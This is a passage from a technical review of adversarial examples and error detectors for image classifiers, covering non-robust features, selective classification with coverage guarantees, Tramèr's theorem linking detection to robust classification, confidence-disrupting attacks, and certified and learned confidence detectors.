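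The new classifier was right on 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test pictures when the researchers had chosen the new classes at random, and on 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule, such as always relabelling dogs as cats. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The small changes must therefore have contained information that also helps to classify real cats.

Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the attacks can also add faint traces of robust features, which may explain some of the 63.3%. In a version of the experiment with 88% accuracy, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points. They are less likely to explain the 43.7%, because the visible features in that training set pointed to the wrong answer.

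Not every attack uses such patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed attacks to fool one network but not ten others trained the same way. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new attacks, accuracy on normal pictures was 2.5%. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only cause.

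*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes another cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. This effect is normally small, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once so that their effects add up. In small artificial networks, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis found only indirect evidence in a larger image classifier, ResNet18, because there is no known way to adjust superposition in a real network and observe the result. They suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because the attacks had activated combinations of useful features.

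These explanations are compatible with the geometry that Ford and colleagues describe, since a classifier that adds up thousands of faint features can have a nearly flat boundary very close to ordinary pictures. But the explanations give less reason to expect an attacked picture to resemble a natural error. To the classifier, an attacked picture of a dog may contain strong evidence for "cat", while a blurred one may contain little evidence for any class.

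### Realistic and unrealistic pictures

Most combinations of pixel values look like random noise. Realistic pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible combinations. Researchers call this part the data manifold and often imagine it as a thin curved sheet. An attack that changes pixels freely can move a picture off this sheet and cause an off-manifold error. An on-manifold error occurs on a picture that is still realistic, such as a handwritten 8 with a slightly shorter tail.

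Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this with letters that a program generated from 1,000 fonts, so they knew which pictures were possible. Ordinary attacks left the sheet of possible pictures (the manifold) almost at right angles, and the possible letter closest to an attacked one was almost always the original. They also found attacks that stayed on the sheet, though these were harder to find. They describe these on-manifold errors as essentially failures to generalise, like mistakes on new test pictures.

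Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared natural and adversarial errors more directly. They generated 60-by-60-pixel pictures of curves and trained a network to decide whether each curve crossed itself. A program drew every curve from a list of numbers and calculated the correct answer, so the researchers could change a curve gradually and see when the correct answer changed. They measured a curve's difficulty by the smallest change they found that changed the correct answer. A curve that almost touches itself is close to the true boundary and is hard for people too.

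They trained the network on about 66 million pictures, 55 times as many as in ImageNet, and it classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly. Of the pictures it got wrong, 53% lay very close to the true boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary pictures, so most of the natural errors were on hard cases.

The researchers then attacked the pictures in two ways. One attack changed the numbers that define the curve, which kept the picture realistic. The researchers recalculated the correct answer after each change. The other attack changed the pixels directly, by an L2 distance of 0.15, which people can hardly see.

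| Test | Accuracy | Where the errors lay |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% | Mostly very close to the true boundary |
| Attack on the numbers behind the curve | 94.8% | Closer than ordinary pictures, but not as close as natural errors |
| Attack on the pixels | 12.86% | At almost any distance |
| Attack on the pixels, after training with noise | 92.84% | About as close as natural errors |

The pixel attack worked almost as well on easy pictures, such as an obvious loop, as on hard ones, such as a near miss. When the network was also trained on pictures with random noise, the same attack succeeded mainly on hard pictures.

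This result helps reconcile the different accounts. Noisy pictures also lie off the sheet of realistic ones, where ordinary training gives a network no examples. Mistakes on noisy pictures and mistakes under pixel attacks can therefore have the same cause, as Ford and colleagues argued. Mistakes on clean pictures seem to come mainly from cases that are inherently hard, at least when the network has enough training data.

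That condition rarely holds for photographs. With about 33,000 training pictures instead of 66 million, accuracy on the curves was only 89.35%, so a shortage of examples also causes natural errors. Training with noise was much more effective on the curves than in Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments, but it became somewhat less effective when Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the pictures and scaled up the attack to match. They expect that even a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would leave classifiers open to attack.

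### What this implies for a single detector

A detector could add random noise to a picture and check whether the answer changes. This should catch natural errors close to the classifier's boundary and attacks that stop just beyond it, but it can miss attacks that go further, because the half-space formula works the same way on both sides of the boundary. Suppose a correctly classified picture is 0.23 from the boundary, so that 1% of its noisy copies cross it when σ is 0.1. An attacker who moves the picture by 0.47, which is within the L2 budget of 0.5, can put it about as far beyond the boundary. Only about 1% of the noisy copies then cross back, so the wrong answer is as stable as the right one was.

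Confidence has the same weakness, and an attacker can sometimes exploit it by changing the image only slightly more. In one CIFAR-10 example from Ford and colleagues, increasing the image's distance from the original from 0.12 to 0.19 raised the probability of the wrong class from 61.4% to 99%.

High confidence is also a poor sign that a picture is realistic. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) altered random noise until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real pictures of one class. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that almost any picture has a confidently misclassified image close by. Across 18 networks, those whose images varied in fewer dimensions withstood attacks better.

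A test of whether a picture is realistic should therefore catch many pixel attacks that a confidence check misses, but it would not catch natural errors on realistic pictures. The test is also hard to build for photographs, because nobody has an exact description of which ones are realistic. Kindermans and Staats blame this difficulty for the failure of earlier defences based on the same idea.

Another option is to compare the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier and flag disagreements. A second network trained in the same way should catch Nakkiran's attacks but miss many ordinary ones, which often fool both networks. An adversarially trained network relies less on non-robust features, so it should catch more of the attacks that use them, but it may still make the same mistake as the first classifier on a blurred or ambiguous picture.

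The table lists what these findings imply for attackers who don't know about the detector. Its entries are inferences, since none of the experiments tested a detector of this kind.

| What the detector checks | Natural errors on clean pictures | Pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, or an answer that changes in noise | Should catch many | Should catch those that stop near the boundary |
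| Whether the picture is realistic | Should miss most | Should catch many, if the test is accurate |
| Whether a similar network agrees | Should catch mistakes the networks don't share | Should catch attacks that fool only one network |
| Whether an adversarially trained network agrees | Should catch mistakes the networks don't share | Should catch many that use non-robust features |

A detector could combine closeness to the boundary with a test of realism, and could also learn a useful combination from examples. Later experiments found that predictors trained on attacked pictures can recognise natural errors too, so the signals partly overlap. An attacker who knew about such a combination would need a realistic picture that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. In the experiment with curves, realistic attacks rarely succeeded. For photographs, researchers can't yet measure how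 common such pictures are, because they can't calculate the correct answer for every realistic change.

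## What a detector must achieve against mistakes and against attacks (2017 to 2022)

Researchers measure a detector's success differently for natural errors and for attacks. A detector that misses one natural error in five can still be useful, because it keeps the other four from the user, but if it misses one attack in five, an attacker can look for the attacks it misses and use only those. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that works against every allowed change to the input is almost as hard to build as a classifier that does.

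### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied an older framework for rejection to deep networks. They describe a system as a pair (f, g). The classifier f has an answer for every input. The selection function g is 1 if the system gives the user that answer and 0 if it rejects the input. The share of inputs answered and the error rate among those answers are then:

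coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / coverage

Here E is the average over all inputs, y is the correct class, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 pictures wrong, and a detector rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,550 | 100 | 8,650 |
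| Rejected | 950 | 400 | 1,350 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The system accepts 86.5% of answers, and the error rate among accepted answers falls from 5% to about 1.2%. But it withholds more than two correct answers for every error it catches.

The same detector would leave a higher error rate among accepted answers with a worse classifier. If 2,000 of the 10,000 answers were wrong, it would accept 7,200 right answers and 400 wrong ones, a selective risk of 5.3%. Selective risk therefore depends on how many of the classifier's answers are wrong, which an attacker can influence, as well as on the detector's catch rate and false alarm rate.

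Chow's rule sets the threshold from the cost of a rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that this cost is often hard to state, for example when an autopilot hands control back to a driver. As *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains, a developer can instead fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise selective risk.

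### A threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv fixed the risk and designed a procedure that keeps the true error rate below a chosen target with high probability. It needs a classifier, a confidence score and a set of labelled pictures:

1. Rank the pictures by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the wrong answers among the pictures above the threshold.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count.
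4. If this rate is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more pictures. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

The third step matters because a small sample can look better than the system really is. Suppose the detector accepts 1,000 pictures and every answer is right. If the true error rate were b, the chance of 1,000 right answers in a row would be (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 0.001 when b is about 0.69%. The developer can then state that the true rate is below 0.69%, with at most a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading. (The full procedure is slightly stricter because it tries several thresholds.)

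The procedure was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of 6.46%, with the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. About 5,000 images were used to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it.

| Target error rate | Error rate on new pictures | Coverage on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 4% | 3.80% | 93.2% |
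| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

On ImageNet, the procedure could guarantee a top-5 error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried a dropout score, similar to the one that was hardest to defeat in Carlini and Wagner's test of ten detectors. It did about as well as the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but much worse on ImageNet, where the top-1 error rate at 60% coverage was above 20% with the dropout score and 10% with the maximum softmax probability. So a score that is relatively good against attacks isn't necessarily the best for natural errors.

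The guarantee assumes that new pictures come from the same population as the labelled ones. The procedure does not limit the error rate on pictures that an attacker has chosen or altered.

### Robust accuracy with detection

An attacker could try one attack after another against the detector in the example. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of ten got past would be 89%. An attacker who knows the detector can do better by calculating a change to the picture that the detector will accept. So catching 80% of the pictures made by one attack program doesn't show that 80% of pictures are safe.

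Tramèr's definition counts pictures instead of attacks. It gives the system a detection output, ⊥, in addition to the usual classes. For a distance d and a budget ε, the robust risk with detection is

E[ max 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

where f(x) is now the output of the whole system, the maximum covers every altered picture x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, and the expression 1{…} is 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The system succeeds on a picture only if it accepts and correctly classifies the unaltered version, and either rejects or correctly classifies every allowed alteration. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of pictures on which it succeeds. The requirement for unaltered pictures prevents a system from getting a perfect score by rejecting everything.

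In the example, the system accepts and correctly classifies 8,550 of the 10,000 unaltered pictures, so its robust accuracy with detection can't exceed 85.5%. If an attacker can find a successful change for 20% of those 8,550 pictures, robust accuracy falls to 68.4%. If the attacker can find one for every picture, it falls to 0, even if the detector catches four out of five changes chosen without knowledge of it.

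The measures for mistakes and attacks reward different behaviour:

| Event | Effect on coverage and selective risk | Effect on robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detector rejects a wrong answer to an unaltered picture | Lowers coverage, removes an error | Failure |
| Detector accepts a wrong answer to an unaltered picture | Raises selective risk | Failure |
| Detector rejects a right answer to an unaltered picture | Lowers coverage | Failure |
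| Detector accepts a wrong answer to an altered picture | Counts only if the test includes that picture | Failure |
| Detector rejects a right answer to an altered picture | Counts only if the test includes that picture | No penalty |

Tramèr's measure does not count the 400 natural errors that the detector in the example catches. A detector that missed all 500 would score the same if it treated the other pictures the same way. The measure also assumes that rejecting an altered picture is never an error, however slight the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) criticise this assumption in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. A test of one detector for both kinds of error therefore needs both sets of figures.

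### Attacks that leave the answers unchanged

An attacker can also damage a detector without causing new wrong answers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack that lowers the classifier's confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones.

Suppose a detector accepts answers with a maximum softmax probability of at least 0.7. It accepts a right answer at 0.84 and rejects a wrong one at 0.55. If an attacker alters the two pictures so that these values become 0.60 and 0.80, the detector rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. The classifier's accuracy doesn't change, so a developer who monitors only accuracy won't notice.

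The attack takes a single step like the one used on the panda, but the step is chosen to change the confidence score instead of the loss. If the step changes the predicted class, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by averaging selective risk over all levels of coverage. The table gives this average for EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet network whose accuracy stayed at 77.67% throughout. The changes are on a scale from 0 to 1.

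| Largest change to a pixel value | Attacker knows the classifier | Attacker uses other networks as stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.0005 | 29.2% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 55.3% | 18.5% |
| 0.05 | not tested | 30.1% |

When the attacker knew the classifier and changes were limited to 0.005, almost all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong. The average change was only 0.0026, less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Rounding to the nearest step would erase changes of 0.0005, so an attacker who had to submit an ordinary image file couldn't use them.

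Training a network to choose which inputs to reject, as SelectiveNet does, didn't prevent the attack. One version trained on CIFAR-10 answered 77.8% of pictures with an error rate of 0.67%, which the attack raised to 8.29% at the same coverage. The network's error rate over all pictures was 6.46%, so picking at random which pictures to answer would have led to fewer errors than using the selector. Averaging several networks made the attack less effective, but standard adversarial training gave no significant protection.

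A practical weakness of the attack is that the attacker needs to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate classifier could supply this information. Some attackers may not need it. For example, someone who wants a lender to approve bad loans could raise the confidence of every approval.

This attack doesn't reduce robust accuracy with detection. When the classifier is right, the attack can only make the system reject an altered picture, which carries no penalty. When the classifier is wrong, the attack hides a natural error from the detector, but the picture already counted as a failure. A system could therefore have high robust accuracy with detection and still fail to catch its ordinary mistakes whenever somebody tampers with its inputs.

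### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr proved a limit on how much easier it can be to reject an attacked picture than to classify it correctly, even though the detector doesn't need to work out the right class. A system with a robust accuracy with detection of, say, 75% at budget ε can be converted into a classifier that never rejects anything and has a robust accuracy of at least 75% at budget ε/2.

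The classifier handles a possibly altered picture x̂ as follows:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the class it gives for that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the original system succeeds on an unaltered picture x of class y. This means it accepts x as y and, for every picture within ε of x, either answers y or rejects. An attacker then moves x to a picture x̂ at most ε/2 away.

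If the system accepts x̂, its answer must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x.

If the system rejects x̂, the search always finds an accepted picture, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find a different accepted picture, x′, first. But x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x and the system's answer for x′ must also be y.

The new classifier is thus right on every picture where the original system succeeded, even after any change of size up to ε/2. It is also at least as accurate as the original system on unaltered pictures, because it copies every answer that the system accepts.

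An example on a line shows where the factor of two comes from. An unaltered cat picture is at 0, and ε is 8. The system answers "cat" between −3 and 3, rejects everything else up to a distance of 8, and answers "dog" beyond that. If an attacker moves the picture to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8, and the only answer it finds is "cat". If the attacker could move it to 5, the classifier would search from 1 to 9 and might find "dog" first.

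Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. A receiver who gets 011 can tell that something went wrong, whether one bit or two changed. The receiver can detect up to two errors this way but can correct only one, because choosing the closer of 000 and 111 gives the wrong message if two bits changed.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse also holds. A classifier with a given robust accuracy at ε/2 can be turned into a system whose robust accuracy with detection at ε is at least as high. The system classifies x̂, then searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the classifier puts in a different class. It rejects x̂ if it finds one and otherwise gives the classifier's answer.

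If the classifier is right everywhere within ε/2 of an unaltered picture x of class y, the search around x finds no other class, so the system accepts x and returns y.

If an attacker moves x by at most ε to a picture x̂ that the classifier gets wrong, the picture halfway between them is at most ε/2 from each. For L2 and L-infinity, this is the pixel-by-pixel average of the two. The classifier puts the halfway picture in class y because it is within ε/2 of x. The search around x̂ covers that picture too, so it finds a class that differs from the wrong answer, and the system rejects x̂.

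This conversion can make the system worse on unaltered pictures, because it rejects any that lie within ε/2 of a picture the classifier assigns to a different class. For example, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's survey, converted into a detector for a budget of 16/255, would reject roughly 18% of all unaltered pictures despite classifying them correctly. That figure is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures minus its robust accuracy at 8/255.

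### What the slow classifier implies

Nobody could run these searches in full. If a CIFAR-10 detector has a budget of 8/255, the classifier built from it must search within 4/255. Each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to nine levels, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ possible pictures. A faster search could miss the accepted picture that the proof relies on.

Tramèr argues that the theorem is still useful for judging whether a detector claim is plausible. The slow classifier uses the original detector unchanged and needs no additional training data. If the detector's reported figures imply that this classifier would have far higher robust accuracy than any known classifier, either the detector's inventors have unknowingly made a major discovery about classification or the figures are wrong.

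This argument depends on whether unlimited computing time would make attacked pictures much easier to classify. If it would, the slow classifier could be much better than existing ones without contradiction. Tramèr's evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited mainly by a lack of data. Schmidt and others proved that, in one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more training examples however much computing power is available. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks can also reach 100% robust accuracy on their own training pictures, so their difficulty is generalising to new ones.

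But extra computation can help in some settings. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task in which a defender who does more computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with the same resources. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and concerns a generative task, where one question can have many valid answers. The result shows that Tramèr's argument doesn't hold in every setting, but it doesn't show that a slow image classifier would be more robust.

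Some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. If every classifier with a given accuracy on ordinary inputs must fail on 30% of inputs at ε, every detector with that accuracy must fail on at least 30% at 2ε. Otherwise, the theorem could be used to turn the detector into a classifier that breaks the limit. The conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and others proved for certain tasks therefore applies to detectors too. Proofs that robust classifiers take too long to find or run don't carry over, because the classifier in the theorem is itself slow.

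### The claims of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Most of the papers didn't report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimated it from the figures they did give:

robust risk with detection ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error

FPR is the share of unaltered pictures that the detector rejects, FNR is the share of attacks that it misses, and clean error is the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures. The three are added because each can cause a failure. For the invented detector with 10% false alarms, 20% missed attacks and 5% clean error, the sum is 35%, so its robust accuracy with detection would be at least 65%. The true figure could be higher because the same picture can count toward more than one of these rates. An AUROC alone isn't enough for this calculation, so Tramèr left out papers that reported only AUROC.

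For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier more robust than the best then known. Miller and others, for example, reported figures that imply 75% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9. The corresponding classifier would have 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. The 12 also include the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues and a detector by Raghuram and others. Only the results for the detectors of Roth and others and of Jha and others implied classifiers less robust than the best known.

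| Detector | Data set and budget ε | Implied robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and others | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and others | CIFAR-10, L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and others | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
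| Jha and others | ImageNet, L-infinity, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

The figures are high mainly because most of the papers tested only a fixed list of attacks. Tramèr treated these results as estimates of the worst case, which is a stronger claim than some of the researchers had tested. A paper can correctly report good detection of four attack programs. The theorem contradicts only the further conclusion that the detector would withstand any attack within the budget.

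Raghuram and others tested their detector with adaptive attacks, but their MNIST test allowed an L2 change of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace the picture with an ordinary example of another class, which no detector could recognise as an attack. The reported miss rate of at most 5% was therefore low because the attack was weak.

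A claim below the limit passes this check but can still be wrong, and researchers have to attack the detector to find out. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) notes that researchers still mostly test detectors against attackers who know nothing about the detector.

### The limit in 2026

The limit rises when classifiers improve. The table lists the most robust classifiers that Bunzel found on RobustBench in 2026. It also gives the budget at which a detector with a higher figure than theirs would imply a new record for classifiers.

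| Data set and distance | Classifier's budget | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy | Detector's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 16/255 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8/255 |

All four records use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method for improving adversarially trained networks. It blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average, which leaves an attacker fewer small changes to exploit. The newest classifier on RobustBench also dates from 2024, so the table may miss later progress.

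Even with these improvements, some old detection claims remain implausible. Lee and colleagues' result implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. The current record is 75.28% at 8/255, and a larger perturbation budget can only make the task harder.

Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size and with the amount and quality of training data. They predict that it will level off near 90%, and estimate from a small test that people would reach about the same level. Even within the L-infinity budget, some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer fits its original label. A classifier should not be expected to return the original label for such a picture, but a detector can still reject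 it.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that adding its detector to an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% under an adaptive attack. With another classifier, which alone withstood only 6.84% of attacks, the combined figure was 77.44%. If these were robust accuracies with detection in Tramèr's sense, they would imply classifiers with the same figures at half the perturbation budget. But the paper estimates the combined figure by adding the attacks that the classifier withstands to those that the detector catches, without subtracting the unaltered pictures that the detector rejects. That subtraction is needed before comparing the results with the best classifiers.

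### Detectors with a proof

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can succeed on a given picture, so their figures don't depend on how good the test attacks were. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier from 2020 with a certified detector that Sheikholeslami and others published in 2021. The classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while the detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255.

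These results fit the theorem, but they don't test it. Tramèr notes that extra computing time can clearly help with certificates, since a program with enough time could check every allowed change to a picture. A certified detector could therefore have done much better than the certified classifier without implying any improvement in the underlying network. The close match suggests only that detection doubled the budget these particular techniques could handle.

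Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, built a detector that avoids the impossible search. It uses the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change as the picture changes. Suppose moving a picture by an L2 distance of 1 can change the gap between any two class scores by at most 1.4. An attack limited to a distance of 0.3 can then change the gap by at most 0.42. If the classifier correctly scored "cat" above "dog" before the attack, "dog" can lead by at most 0.42 afterward. A detector that rejects every answer with a lead of 0.42 or less therefore catches every successful attack within that distance.

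Half this threshold would be enough for Tramèr's measure. If the detector accepts only leads above 0.21, an attack on an accepted cat picture has to turn a lead of more than 0.21 for "cat" into a lead of more than 0.21 for "dog". That shift of more than 0.42 exceeds the budget. An attacker could still turn a rejected cat picture into an accepted "dog", but that picture is already a failure under Tramèr's measure because the system rejects its unaltered version.

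Zhang and colleagues tested their rule on SortNet, a network whose design fixes the Lipschitz constant in advance. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every successful attack, as the proof requires, but it also rejected many unaltered pictures:

| L2 budget | Unaltered pictures rejected |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% |

Some of these rejections may be useful, because the classifier gets some of the unaltered pictures wrong and wrong answers often have small leads. The experiment didn't count rejected mistakes separately.

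For ordinary networks, the known limits on the Lipschitz constant are too loose to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a value near each picture. The proof then covers only the attacks for which the estimate is high enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 0.5, one version of the detector caught every attack in the test and had a proof for 78.8% of them. But it also rejected 93.6% of unaltered pictures, which made the network almost unusable. When the classifier was adversarially trained, the detector rejected 32.2% of unaltered pictures and still caught at least 99% of attacks. The detector became practical only after the classifier was more robust, which fits Tramèr's argument.

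Results were better on ImageNet with small budgets. At an L2 budget of 0.1, the same version of the detector caught every attack on a ViT-B/16 network and rejected 3.6% of unaltered pictures. At 0.5, it caught 99% and rejected 15.4%. Zhang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that looked for wrong answers with the largest possible lead. At most 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet got past either version of the detector, and none did on CIFAR-10.

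### What the theorem does not cover

Tramèr's theorem requires the size of a change to be a true distance, for which going from one picture to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. This condition fails for some realistic attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign. Suppose the size of a change is the area of the smallest square patch that covers it. In a 32-by-32-pixel picture, an attacker could change a 5-by-5 patch in one corner and then another in the opposite corner. Each change has a size of 25, but the only square that covers both is the whole picture, which has a size of 1,024. The proof doesn't work for this measure because the combined change can be larger than the sum of the two.

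The theorem also assumes that the attacker can use any change within the budget. An attacker who knows only the classifier may never find the changes that evade the detector, so a detector can do very well in tests against such an attacker without implying a better classifier.

Even against an attacker who knows everything, the factor of two leaves room for a detector to improve robust accuracy. In Tramèr's survey, the best CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255 and 85% at 2/255. A detector could therefore raise robust accuracy at 4/255 from 79% to 85% without implying a classifier that beats the best one at 2/255.

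The theorem does not cover natural errors. Its proof starts from an unaltered picture that the system classifies correctly and considers what happens when someone changes it. If the classifier gets the unaltered picture wrong, the search has no correct answer nearby to recover, and the picture counts as a failure whether or not the detector rejects it. Catching 80% of natural errors therefore implies nothing about robustness to attacks. Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced their CIFAR-10 network's error rate from 6.46% to 0.92% by using only the maximum softmax probability to reject about a fifth of the pictures, without adversarial training.

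## Classifiers trained to refuse doubtful inputs of both kinds (2019 to 2023)

The maximum softmax probability is a by-product of training a network to classify. From 2019, several groups changed the training so that a network would also learn when to reject an input. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) did this for natural errors in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, and later papers applied related ideas to attacks.

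### True-class probability

Suppose a classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for frog. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, 0.6, whatever the picture shows. The true-class probability is the value for the correct class, so it is 0.6 if the picture shows a cat but only 0.3 if it shows a dog. Corbière and colleagues preferred the true-class probability because always taking the largest value makes wrong answers look more trustworthy than they are.

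With K classes, the answer is right if the true-class probability is above 1/2, because no other class can have a higher value. It is wrong if the true-class probability is below 1/K, because the largest of K probabilities is always at least 1/K. Between these limits, the answer can be right or wrong. For example, with ten classes and a true-class probability of 0.4, the answer is right if the runner-up has 0.3 and wrong if another class has 0.5.

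The correct class is unknown during deployment, so this probability can't be calculated. ConfidNet, a small network, estimates it. Corbière and colleagues first trained a classifier in the usual way and froze it. They attached five new layers to its last internal features and trained them to minimise the squared difference between their output and the true-class probability. Finally, they copied the classifier's earlier layers and adjusted the copy together with the new layers. Predictions still came from the original classifier, so its accuracy did not change.

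Compared with the maximum softmax probability, ConfidNet raised the AUROC for detecting natural errors from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100. A dropout score matched ConfidNet's AUROC on CIFAR-10. The gain was larger in the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which rose from 45.4% to 49.9% on CIFAR-10.

ConfidNet has few mistakes to learn from. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its training pictures but only 66.0% of held-out ones. Corbière and colleagues tried holding back 10% of the pictures and training ConfidNet on those instead, much as in the image-flip detector. The results got worse in five of six cases, probably because such a small set contained no more mistakes than the full training set. Estimating a probability seems to help with the shortage, since a version trained only to predict "right" or "wrong" reached 48.0% on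 CIFAR-10 instead of 49.9%. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on ConfidNet, reports that a deeper network made no difference.

Corbière and colleagues did not test attacks. They suggested adversarial training only as a possible way to generate more errors for ConfidNet to learn from.

### Correcting the classifier's confidence

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to attacks in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*. They wanted to reject wrong answers rather than all altered pictures, because adversarially trained classifiers correctly classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

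They first calculated how useful the true-class probability would be if a detector had access to it. The table gives the accuracy of accepted answers on CIFAR-10, with thresholds that reject at most 5% of right answers.

| Classifier and pictures | No rejection | Rejection by maximum softmax probability | Rejection by true-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered | 95.36% | 98.40% | 100% |
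| Ordinary, attacked | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained, unaltered | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Adversarially trained, attacked | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

The difference is large because the true-class probability perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones whenever the classifier gives its answer a probability above one half. If the answer is right, its probability is the true-class probability, which is therefore also above one half. If the answer is wrong, the correct class shares the remaining probability with the other classes, so the true-class probability is below one half. This holds whether the mistake comes from a hard picture, bad weather or an attack.

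The last column of the table is only a ceiling, because a system that knew the true-class probability would hardly need a detector. Pang and colleagues therefore estimate it with a "rectified confidence":

R(x) = p(x) · A(x)

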